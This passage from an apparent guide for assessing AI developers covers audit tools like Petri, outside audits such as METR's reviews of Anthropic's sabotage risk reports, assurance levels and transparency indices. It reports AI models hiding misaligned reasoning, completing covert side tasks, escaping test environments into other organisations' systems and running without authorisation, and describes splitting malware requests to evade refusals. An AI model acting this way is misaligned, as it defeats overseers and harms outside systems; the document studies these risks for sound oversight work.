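| Bloom | Commercial and open | Take from the repository | First release December 19, 2025; now integrated with Petri |
| Inspect | Commercial and open | MIT | 0.3.271, September 26, 2026 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Take from the download page | December 19, 2025 |
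| circuit-tracer | Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 3, GPT-OSS 20B | Take from the repository | 0.5.0, April 18, 2026 |
| Natural language autoencoders | Some open models | Take from the repository | May 7, 2026 |
| OpenAI's sparse models | Only themselves | Take from the repository | November 2025 |

The MIT licence lets anyone use and change the software, including commercially. The licence information for Petri comes from SourceForge, which mirrors the code, and the information for Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). The assessor should update the last column on the cut-off date.

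### A Petri audit from installation to result

Suppose the hospital group wants to know whether Claude Fable 5.2 gives in to a confident but mistaken doctor. Petri has a seed on flattery towards medical authority, among others on sycophancy. The assessor installs the software with "pip install inspect-petri", supplies the access keys for each model provider, and starts with a small run:

```
inspect eval inspect_petri/audit --limit 5 --epochs 5 \
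  -T seed_instructions=tags:sycophancy \
  --model-role target=anthropic/claude-fable-5-2 \
  --model-role judge=JUDGE --model-role auditor=AUDITOR
```

The assessor replaces the words in capitals with the names of two other models. This command runs 25 conversations, five for each of five scenarios. A full run of every seed, with up to 30 turns per conversation, takes a few hours and costs a significant amount in model fees. A group that buys Fable through Amazon's cloud should use Amazon's name for the model, so that it tests the service it will use.

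Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends using the strongest available model as judge and warns that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results. In a comparison between companies, the judges shouldn't all come from one of them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors and three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This gave 1,086 scores per model, but they came from only 181 seeds, so they amount to far fewer than 1,086 independent trials.

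When the run ends, "inspect view" opens the transcripts. The assessor should first read the scores for the quality of the audit itself, which are explained in Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*. These show whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, the conversation went in circles, the scenario was realistic and the target recognised the test. Each claim in the judge's explanation links to a message, so the assessor can check any surprising score by hand.

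The assessor then repeats the run on the rival model, keeping the seeds, auditor, judge and scoring rules the same. Suppose two invented models, Lark and Wren, each go through ten scenarios five times. Lark averages 2.4 out of 10 for sycophancy and Wren averages 3.6, but the whole gap comes from two scenarios in which the auditor failed in every Wren run. The judge gave those runs an average of 8, while Lark averaged 2 on the same two scenarios. If the assessor drops both scenarios for both models, each model averages 2.5.

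If the gap had survived, the assessor could have concluded that Lark flattered simulated users less than Wren did, with this auditor and judge. The scores wouldn't show how often either model flatters real doctors, because they depend on how many of the chosen scenarios invite flattery. Meridian Labs advises comparing differences between runs because judges aren't perfectly calibrated. If the hospital needs a rate, it should use Bloom with scenarios based on its own work.

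Realism remains a problem. Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being evaluated by a median of 47.3%. But several models then took less initiative, probably because they missed opportunities for misconduct that were now less obvious. Bad behaviour may therefore fall after such a change because the test is subtler. Dish, an add-on to Petri, instead runs the audit inside real products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's and Google's coding tools.

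### Access to the model

A free audit tool is of little use if the developer blocks the access it needs or suspends the accounts of people who run it. Meridian Labs warns Petri users that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. A hospital should therefore get the provider's written permission before running an audit, and should never run one from the account that handles its patients' notes.

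| Access | What an outsider can do with it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Read and change activations, retrain the model, keep a fixed copy | Whether they match the version on sale |
| The model's reasoning | Compare its stated reasons with its actions | Whether the provider shows the full text or a summary |
| Token probabilities | See how close the model came to a different answer | How many alternatives the provider shows |
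| Research credits | Run large tests without paying full price | Who chooses the recipients, and on what conditions |
| Specialised access | Test versions without safeguards, or older checkpoints | Whether the tester may publish |
| Bug bounty | Earn a reward for reporting a fault | Which faults qualify |
| Legal protection | Test in good faith without fear of a lawsuit or a ban | Whether it covers both, and publication too |

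Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an outsider needs. If a model fails to refuse a request once in a thousand attempts, an outsider who sees only replies needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the provider shows that the first word of a refusal has a probability of 99.9%, a single call gives a rough estimate of the risk. The estimate is rough because the model can start to refuse and then comply.

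Providers can also withdraw access. Some of Petri's tests use "prefilling", in which the auditor writes the start of the target's reply and the target continues it. Many frontier providers no longer allow this, so Petri now leaves it off by default. An assessor who repeats an old test without prefilling is running a weaker attack.

Bug bounties and legal protection serve different purposes. A company pays bounties for faults on its list, such as a way around its biology filters. A researcher who studies political bias may find nothing on the list that applies, and needs the company to promise not to sue people who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. This promise is most useful when the company specifies which activities it covers and who decides whether a tester acted in good faith.

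According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), five of the thirteen companies it covers release the weights of their flagship models. Wan notes that AI bug bounties are one of only two indicators on which OpenAI discloses enough and Anthropic doesn't. The assessor can fill in the other rows from the company reports on the index's site, after checking whether the policies have changed since the reports were published.

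### Open weights and openness elsewhere

Anyone can download the flagship models of IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, but these companies differ widely in what else they disclose. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 out of 100 on the 2025 index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

The published averages imply that the five still score higher as a group, at about 50, than the eight companies that keep their weights closed, at about 35. This lead comes entirely from IBM, which scored 95, and AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The other three score lower on average than the closed developers.

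The type of customer seems to matter more. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer's weights are closed. The four business-focused companies scored around five times as many points on average as the other nine on the resources used to build a model. This may be because business customers ask for this information before signing a contract, though the index doesn't test that explanation.

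Outsiders also can't use a model's weights to check many of the index's indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. A company can stop disclosing this information while continuing to release models. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 index but not for the 2025 one. The assessor should therefore score weights as a form of access and look for other disclosures separately.

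### Releases that look better than they are

*The tool may no longer work.* Providers change their interfaces, and an unmaintained tool can fail on one company's models while still running on another's. For example, according to Meridian Labs, Petri versions before 3.0.5 described simulated tools in a format that Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok rejected. Inspect is better maintained than most tools, with ten releases in September 2026. Gemma Scope 2's future is less certain because Google's team has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools.

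Updates can also change old results. According to Decode Research's release notes, version 0.3.1 of *circuit-tracer* fixed a bug that had exaggerated the unexplained part of some Llama and Gemma graphs. The assessor should record which version produced each result and where that version came from. The command "pip install circuit-tracer" downloads a package from another programmer's copy of the project, so anyone who wants Decode Research's version should install it from that group's repository.

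*Released tools may be incomplete.* Gemma Scope 2 covered every size of Gemma 3 at its launch, but three weeks later circuit-tracer could draw graphs only for the smallest size and some versions of the next smallest, because the files describing the other models' features weren't ready. Behavioural tests are more often missing their prompts. Two people who run Bloom with different configuration files may be measuring different things under the same name.

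*The terms may forbid publication.* A developer can give researchers generous access and still require its approval before they publish. Outsiders would then see only the findings the developer approved. The assessor should read the access agreement before counting such a programme as transparency, and record "not found" if the agreement isn't public.

*Developers may be able to train models to pass public safety tests.* Anthropic had Claude find ways to improve other models' scores on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved results on benchmarks Claude hadn't seen and on Petri. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, using just over 2,000 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's safety score and a perfect score. The released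 Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

The improvement on unseen tests suggests that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions. But Anthropic calls Petri only a proxy for real misalignment, and didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. A developer could get a good Petri score with little effort and still not know how long the good behaviour will last. Because Petri's seeds are public, developers could also fit their models to the test, even unintentionally. Anthropic has had the most opportunity to do this, since it has used Petri on its own models the longest. The assessor can reduce this problem by writing some new seeds, keeping them private and checking whether the models rank in the same order on them.

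### Why developers hold tools back

Releasing some audit tools would come close to releasing the model itself. The natural language autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is very similar to Opus, which probably explains why Anthropic released trained autoencoders only for open models. Full reasoning text and token probabilities reveal less, but rivals can use them to train imitations.

Developers also have safety reasons for limiting access. The model versions without safeguards that they use to measure dangerous abilities are also the best ones for an attacker to steal. Developers may also keep test questions private to avoid contamination, as OpenAI does with Bio-Probe.

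These are good reasons to withhold weights, unprotected versions and some test questions, but much weaker reasons to refuse research credits, which cost money without revealing anything new about the model. They hardly apply to legal protection, since a company can promise not to punish good-faith testers without handing over any weights, data or tools. If a developer cites security for keeping its model closed, the assessor should check whether it has at least made that promise.

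## Grading external audits and evaluations

A few organisations, including METR, SecureBio and some government institutes, have access that most outsiders lack. They test models before release, read confidential documents or question staff, then publish part of what they learn. Their reports can answer questions that a developer's own model card leaves open. But the developer usually sets the terms, and "independently tested" in a launch announcement could mean anything from an afternoon with the public product to several months of work inside the company.

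### Seven questions for any outside assessment

1. Who did the work? System cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, so nobody can look up their expertise. A named tester should disclose shares in the developer, recent jobs there, and any part it had in designing the safeguards it tested.
2. Who paid, and how much does the tester depend on that money?
3. What access did the tester have? A good report lists what the tester saw, what it asked for and what the developer refused.
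4. How long did the work take? Start and end dates are enough.
5. Which versions and risks did it cover, and which did it leave out?
6. Who controlled publication? A developer can reasonably check a draft for secrets, but it shouldn't be able to change the conclusions.
7. Is the full report public? If parts are missing, the assessor should find out whether anyone independent has read them.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they add that an auditor paid a flat fee may still fear losing the next contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay below such a limit because so few companies build frontier models. Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem, because an unpaid tester still needs the developer's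 goodwill to get access next time.

The answers to most of these questions would be in the contract between tester and developer, but it is usually confidential. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for pre-deployment testing. If a developer hasn't published its terms, the assessor has to rely on the tester's account of them, and should enter "not found" for any question that account doesn't cover.

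### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The level doesn't measure how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a company is careless.

In the table, black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access adds the rest of the model's internals. The last column gives the team's forecast from January 2026.

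| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with written reasoning and token probabilities; safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests of dangerous abilities, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions, computing use and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests, looking for deliberate underperformance, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
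| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, interpretability research, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspection of sites | Hardware checks, several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Perhaps late 2027 |

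At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor could easily miss an ability that only skilled elicitation brings out, or a training run the company didn't mention.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, so it can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded company that is trying to cheat, and its standard comes from the verification of arms-control treaties.

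The team estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 a million dollars or more, and the top two levels several million a year, though it calls these figures very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of late 2025 at AAL-1. They found that most testers had only black-box access and assessed one model at one point in time. Few testers looked at how a company made decisions or how well its safeguards worked across products, and companies often updated their systems without letting testers examine them again. Even the best assessments relied heavily on what the developer said. Reaching AAL-2 would have required better ways to protect trade secrets during audits and more standardized methods.

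The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, which is a conflict of interest, though AAL-1 is the lowest grade on the scale.

An assessment can fit several levels at once. For example, METR has read confidential documents, which fits AAL-2, but had no way to inspect the training process those documents describe. If the tester hasn't stated a level, the assessor should identify the evidence the conclusion most depends on and assign the level at which the tester checked it.

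### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An auditor can be correct about everything it examined and still leave readers with a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

They call the first "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the best-known or best-behaved model and misses a riskier one. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report illustrates this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. An auditor who tested only Mythos 5 could have underestimated the capability of Anthropic's in-house models even if the test results were accurate.

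Configuration drift occurs when the company changes the system around the model after the audit. It might connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. SecureBio's refusal tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how much such settings can matter. The hospital group should worry most about this error, because it would buy Fable through Amazon's cloud, while an auditor may have tested Anthropic's own service.

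A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model might refuse to write a complete piece of malware but write each component when asked separately. An agent that splits the job into small requests could then assemble the malware without a single refusal. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

The last kind concerns security. A company may protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights exposed on its internal network. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor praised. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

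The assessor can guard against all four by writing down the narrowest claim the audit supports, such as "Mythos 5, with standard safeguards, in June". Any broader claim about the company needs separate evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) examined the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by planting a hidden flaw in code or corrupting a successor's training data. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one from its own staff and one from METR.

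METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is unusually open about how METR did the work, so the assessor can answer nearly all the questions from it.

| Question | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | METR; a few of its staff had earlier given informal comments on drafts | Good; METR disclosed the comments |
| Who paid? | No statement in the review | Not found |
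| What access? | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, one formal staff interview | Good on documents, weak on staff and systems |
| How long? | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | Good |
| Which versions and risks? | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1; sabotage only | Clear but narrow |
| Who controlled publication? | Anthropic checked the text under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing | Fair |
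| Is the full report public? | Yes, but Anthropic's answers to a key checklist are not | Fair |

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason in writing about a misaligned goal, especially if training had discouraged it. METR also thought that evaluation awareness could have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed for.

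The most valuable part of METR's review came from a follow-up question. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded the model for producing innocent-looking reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such reward was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

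An outsider who read only the published report would not have known to ask. But METR couldn't inspect the training process, so it probably wouldn't have found the mistake if Anthropic had repeated its first answer. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its methods would not hold up against a developer determined to game the review.

METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. This is a good arrangement, but METR completed only one interview before publication, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used for training had increased from earlier models to Opus 4. Those estimates were part of the only redacted material that affected METR's assessment.

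METR's final review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic fixed many of these before publication. This improved the published report, but a reader who counts only the remaining issues will underestimate how many METR found. An assessor comparing developers should look for the earlier count, which METR gives in a footnote.

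In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed with the conclusion but objected to the evidence more strongly than before. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to show that the model's ability to work alone was limited, and METR didn't think such a survey would reliably detect a dangerous new ability. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

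In announcing that review, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's agreement therefore rests partly on evidence from after the release, as it also did for automated research. A buyer who wants to know whether the release decision was sound should give that agreement less weight.

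The review also describes a fault in Anthropic's experiments that the company's public report doesn't mention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

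METR's third review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), had a different limitation. It examines that section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time it appeared in May, Anthropic had already published a card for Mythos Preview, a more capable model outside the review's scope. An assessor who cited the review as evidence about "Anthropic's models" would be committing portfolio blindness.

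### Rivals, specialists and a company-wide pilot

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

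The testers were highly skilled, and each company had a commercial reason to look for the other's faults. But both knew they were about to publish findings about each other's models, which may have encouraged restraint. The models were already on sale, so the results couldn't affect the decision to release them. Neither company audited the other's training data, unreleased models or decision-making. The exchange is therefore useful evidence of how a few models behave, but it shows almost nothing about how either company manages risk.

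METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an attempt to assess whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally, including the risk of agents starting to run without authorisation. This addresses portfolio blindness, because the most capable agents may never go on sale. METR also states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, and every redacted audit should include a similar statement.

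The pilot is broader than METR's reviews of single documents, but its assessment window ran only from February 16 to March 16. Before assigning the pilot to AAL-2, the assessor would need to confirm that METR examined logs and decision records at each company and repeated some of the companies' own tests.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR had an early version of Mythos Preview for a limited time when it tested the model in March 2026. METR estimated that the model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The tests were reaching the limit of what they could measure, a problem that more access wouldn't have solved. An assessor should record the interval, because "16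 hours" alone suggests far more precision than METR had.

SecureBio's November report on GPT-6.2 Astra is among the newest outside assessments of the models on sale in December 2026. SecureBio had access to variants without safeguards, and it published its own report, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's summary. For a buyer worried about biological misuse, the report is stronger evidence than a broad review that covers biology briefly. It provides no evidence about whether Astra deceives its users, how well OpenAI protects the weights, or what OpenAI's unreleased models can do.

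Anthropic's newest flagship, Mythos 5.2, also has an outside evaluation, but METR's report on the model's abilities appears inside Anthropic's own card. The assessor should check whether METR wrote the text, whether Anthropic could edit it, and whether METR has published a longer version. METR's October study of AI research at Anthropic was heavily redacted, which is a reason for caution.

### What developers report and promise

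For the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey that included six questions on external safety testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Replies from all the companies could have made these comparisons much easier, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. Anything about those four that only the survey could have established should be coded "not found".

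The institute published the replies in an appendix, where an assessor can compare them question by question. They are the companies' own statements, but the named testers may be able to confirm them. Financial ties need particular care because a company might truthfully state that it didn't pay for a favourable result, yet have covered the tester's costs, supplied free computing power or hired the same firm as a consultant. The assessor should record each kind of tie separately and ask both parties about any that the reply leaves out.

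| Developer | Replied to the survey | The index's comments on outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Strong external testing with a varied group of testers |
| Anthropic | Yes | Safety framework commits the company to third-party audits |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Should establish an independent audit |
| Meta | Yes | Should establish ways to audit its safety framework; its bug bounties cover factors in catastrophic risk |
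| Z.ai | Yes | None in the summary |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | No | None in the summary |

OpenAI gets credit for tests that outsiders have carried out, which also helped it lead the index's section on risk assessment, while Anthropic gets credit here for a promise of audits. An assessor should record completed tests and promised audits separately, because a company could otherwise look good for years on promises alone.

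Promises about publication are especially rare. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, reported that none of the 12 companies' frameworks they studied committed the company to letting outside findings be published without interference. Anthropic didn't interfere with METR's 2025 review, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of Anthropic's check. But METR had only an informal understanding that the check was for confidential information and didn't cover its conclusions. A company under more pressure, or with more to hide, could use the same kind of agreement to delay or weaken an embarrassing report.

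The grade for publication should depend on the written terms as well as on whether the tester was able to publish freely. A tester who had a contractual right to publish deserves more trust than one who had no such right but published without interference from the developer.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now promised to hire outside auditors. Their chief executives or other leaders, including Elon Musk for SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

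*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord also asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently reported four cases of Claude models leaving test environments and entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing.

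The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies agreed on dates in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, citing a White House statement.

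| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have its independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

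The auditor's findings have no deadline. Even an AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks, so an auditor hired on December 31 will have little to show a board committee that meets in January. An AAL-2 audit could not be finished by then. The companies also don't have to set their minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditor. Until then, the auditor may have no agreed standard for judging the controls, unless it uses the company's safety framework or a law.

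The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. But according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the White House statement has both the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety". Monitoring is part of what an auditor should check, so an auditor that also did the monitoring would be assessing its own work.

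Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, argues more broadly that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its safeguards and limit the audit to a narrow scope, and customers could mistake the favourable result for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, transparent methods and independent checks on the auditors' work.

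Fortune discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, so the assessor should be more sceptical of the recommendation on accreditation than of the rest. But the gaps are real. Brundage and colleagues proposed much the same safeguards months before the accord existed, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover a firm that only runs tests on a model and never looks at the company.

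The deadlines also don't require anyone to publish an audit report. The accord is much weaker on this point than Illinois's law, which will make large developers publish a redacted copy of each audit from 2028. For a comparison with a cut-off of December 31, 2026, an assessor is likely to find at most the name of an auditor. If a company announces one, the assessor should enter the name and leave the other six questions open. Hiring an auditor is evidence that the company intends to be audited, and it shouldn't raise the company's grade for outside assessments.

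### Government tests under an unpublished framework

Brundage and colleagues credit two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. In some of these tests, they had deeper access than most private testers get, including to models' written reasoning and internal documents.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order to expand this kind of testing in the United States. Newsday (2026) reported that the order sets up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary. The government has published the order but not the framework that implements it.

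The advocacy group ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, urged Trump to publish the White House's AI framework. The signatories accept the aim of reviewing frontier models but object to a confidential process. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Like developers, the government has good reasons to keep its test questions private. But those reasons hardly apply to the rules about which models qualify, how long a test lasts, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. Unless these rules are published, outsiders can't tell whether a model that went through the process met a demanding standard.

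If a developer announces that the US government tested its model, the assessor should record the test as "done but unpublished" and cite the developer's statement as the source. The entry can count as evidence that the developer allowed the test, but not that the model passed, because there may have been no pass mark.

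## Scoring developers and using existing indices

After studying a developer's evaluations, interpretability research, tools and outside audits, an assessor still has to compare that developer with others. Several groups publish such comparisons as scores. Using these can save weeks of work, but the same company can rank near the top of one index and at the bottom of another, so the assessor needs to know how each index calculates its scores.

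### Four indices and their results

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions, called indicators, about what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company earns one point for each sufficient answer, with no partial credit. For the 2025 edition, the team sent all 13 companies their draft scores for corrections and additions. The final average was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

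The average was 58 a year earlier, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the team's own summary, presents the change as a fall in transparency. But the team also changed the criteria in 2025, writing 55 new indicators and keeping only nine unchanged. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The 17-point drop therefore reflects harder questions and a different set of companies, as well as some real losses of transparency, such as OpenAI's decision to stop naming its computing provider. IBM and Writer raised their scores despite the harder questions.

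The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute is much broader. Its July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, including benchmark results, military use and whistleblower protection. Only one domain, information sharing, is mainly about disclosure. Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected up to June 3, 2026, and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0, then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

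SaferAI rates only companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0% to 100%, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment already made by any of the companies on each criterion would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic.

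The AI Transparency Atlas by Mamirov and colleagues measures how complete a model's public documentation is. Software searches the web for each topic. Three language models then independently label what it finds "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the majority label counts. Safety evaluations account for 25% of the total score, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, account for another 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars.

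Here are the results of the first three indices for companies that appear in at least two of them.

| Developer | Transparency Index 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI framework score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Amazon | 39 | Not scored | 18% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 33% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | Not scored |
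| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | Not scored |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | Not scored |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | 16% |

One passage in Wan gives Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28 on the Transparency Index, but the reported average of 40.69 is consistent only with scores of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta.

An assessor should check for newer editions before using any of these figures. As of early December 2026, the 2025 Transparency Index and the July 2026 AI Safety Index appear to be the latest. Both indices published editions in December 2025, so new ones could appear soon. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, and those should replace the percentages above. For Anthropic, the percentages above apply to the policy it had before a February 2026 rewrite.

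New indices also appear under similar names. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It is useful to buyers, but it doesn't belong in a transparency score because it measures a model's behaviour.

### Why xAI comes out near both ends

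Mamirov and colleagues scored xAI at about 80% compliance with their framework, alongside Microsoft and Anthropic. The Transparency Index, from about the same time, ranked xAI joint last.

| | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on xAI | Public information on Grok 3, mid-2025 | Documents and conduct up to June 2026 | Safety framework, 2025 | Public web pages, late 2025 |
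| What earns points | Specific disclosures, mostly unrelated to safety tests | Good safety practice, in the reviewers' judgement | Firm, detailed commitments | Complete documentation, especially on safety |
| Who scores | Two researchers for each indicator | Seven experts, though not all in every domain | Researchers, with two more checking | Three language models |
| xAI's result | 14 out of 100, joint last of 13 | 0.65 out of 4.3, seventh of nine | 16%, joint eighth of 12 | About 80%, among the highest |

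The difference in how the two indices weight risk does not explain xAI's low score on the Transparency Index. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while risks and mitigations account for only ten of the Transparency Index's 100 points. xAI earned none of those ten points, so giving them more weight would have lowered its score further. Its 14 points came from disclosures about the model's release (4), desired model behaviour (3), acceptable use (3), safeguards for people who build on the model (2), computing (1) and capabilities (1).

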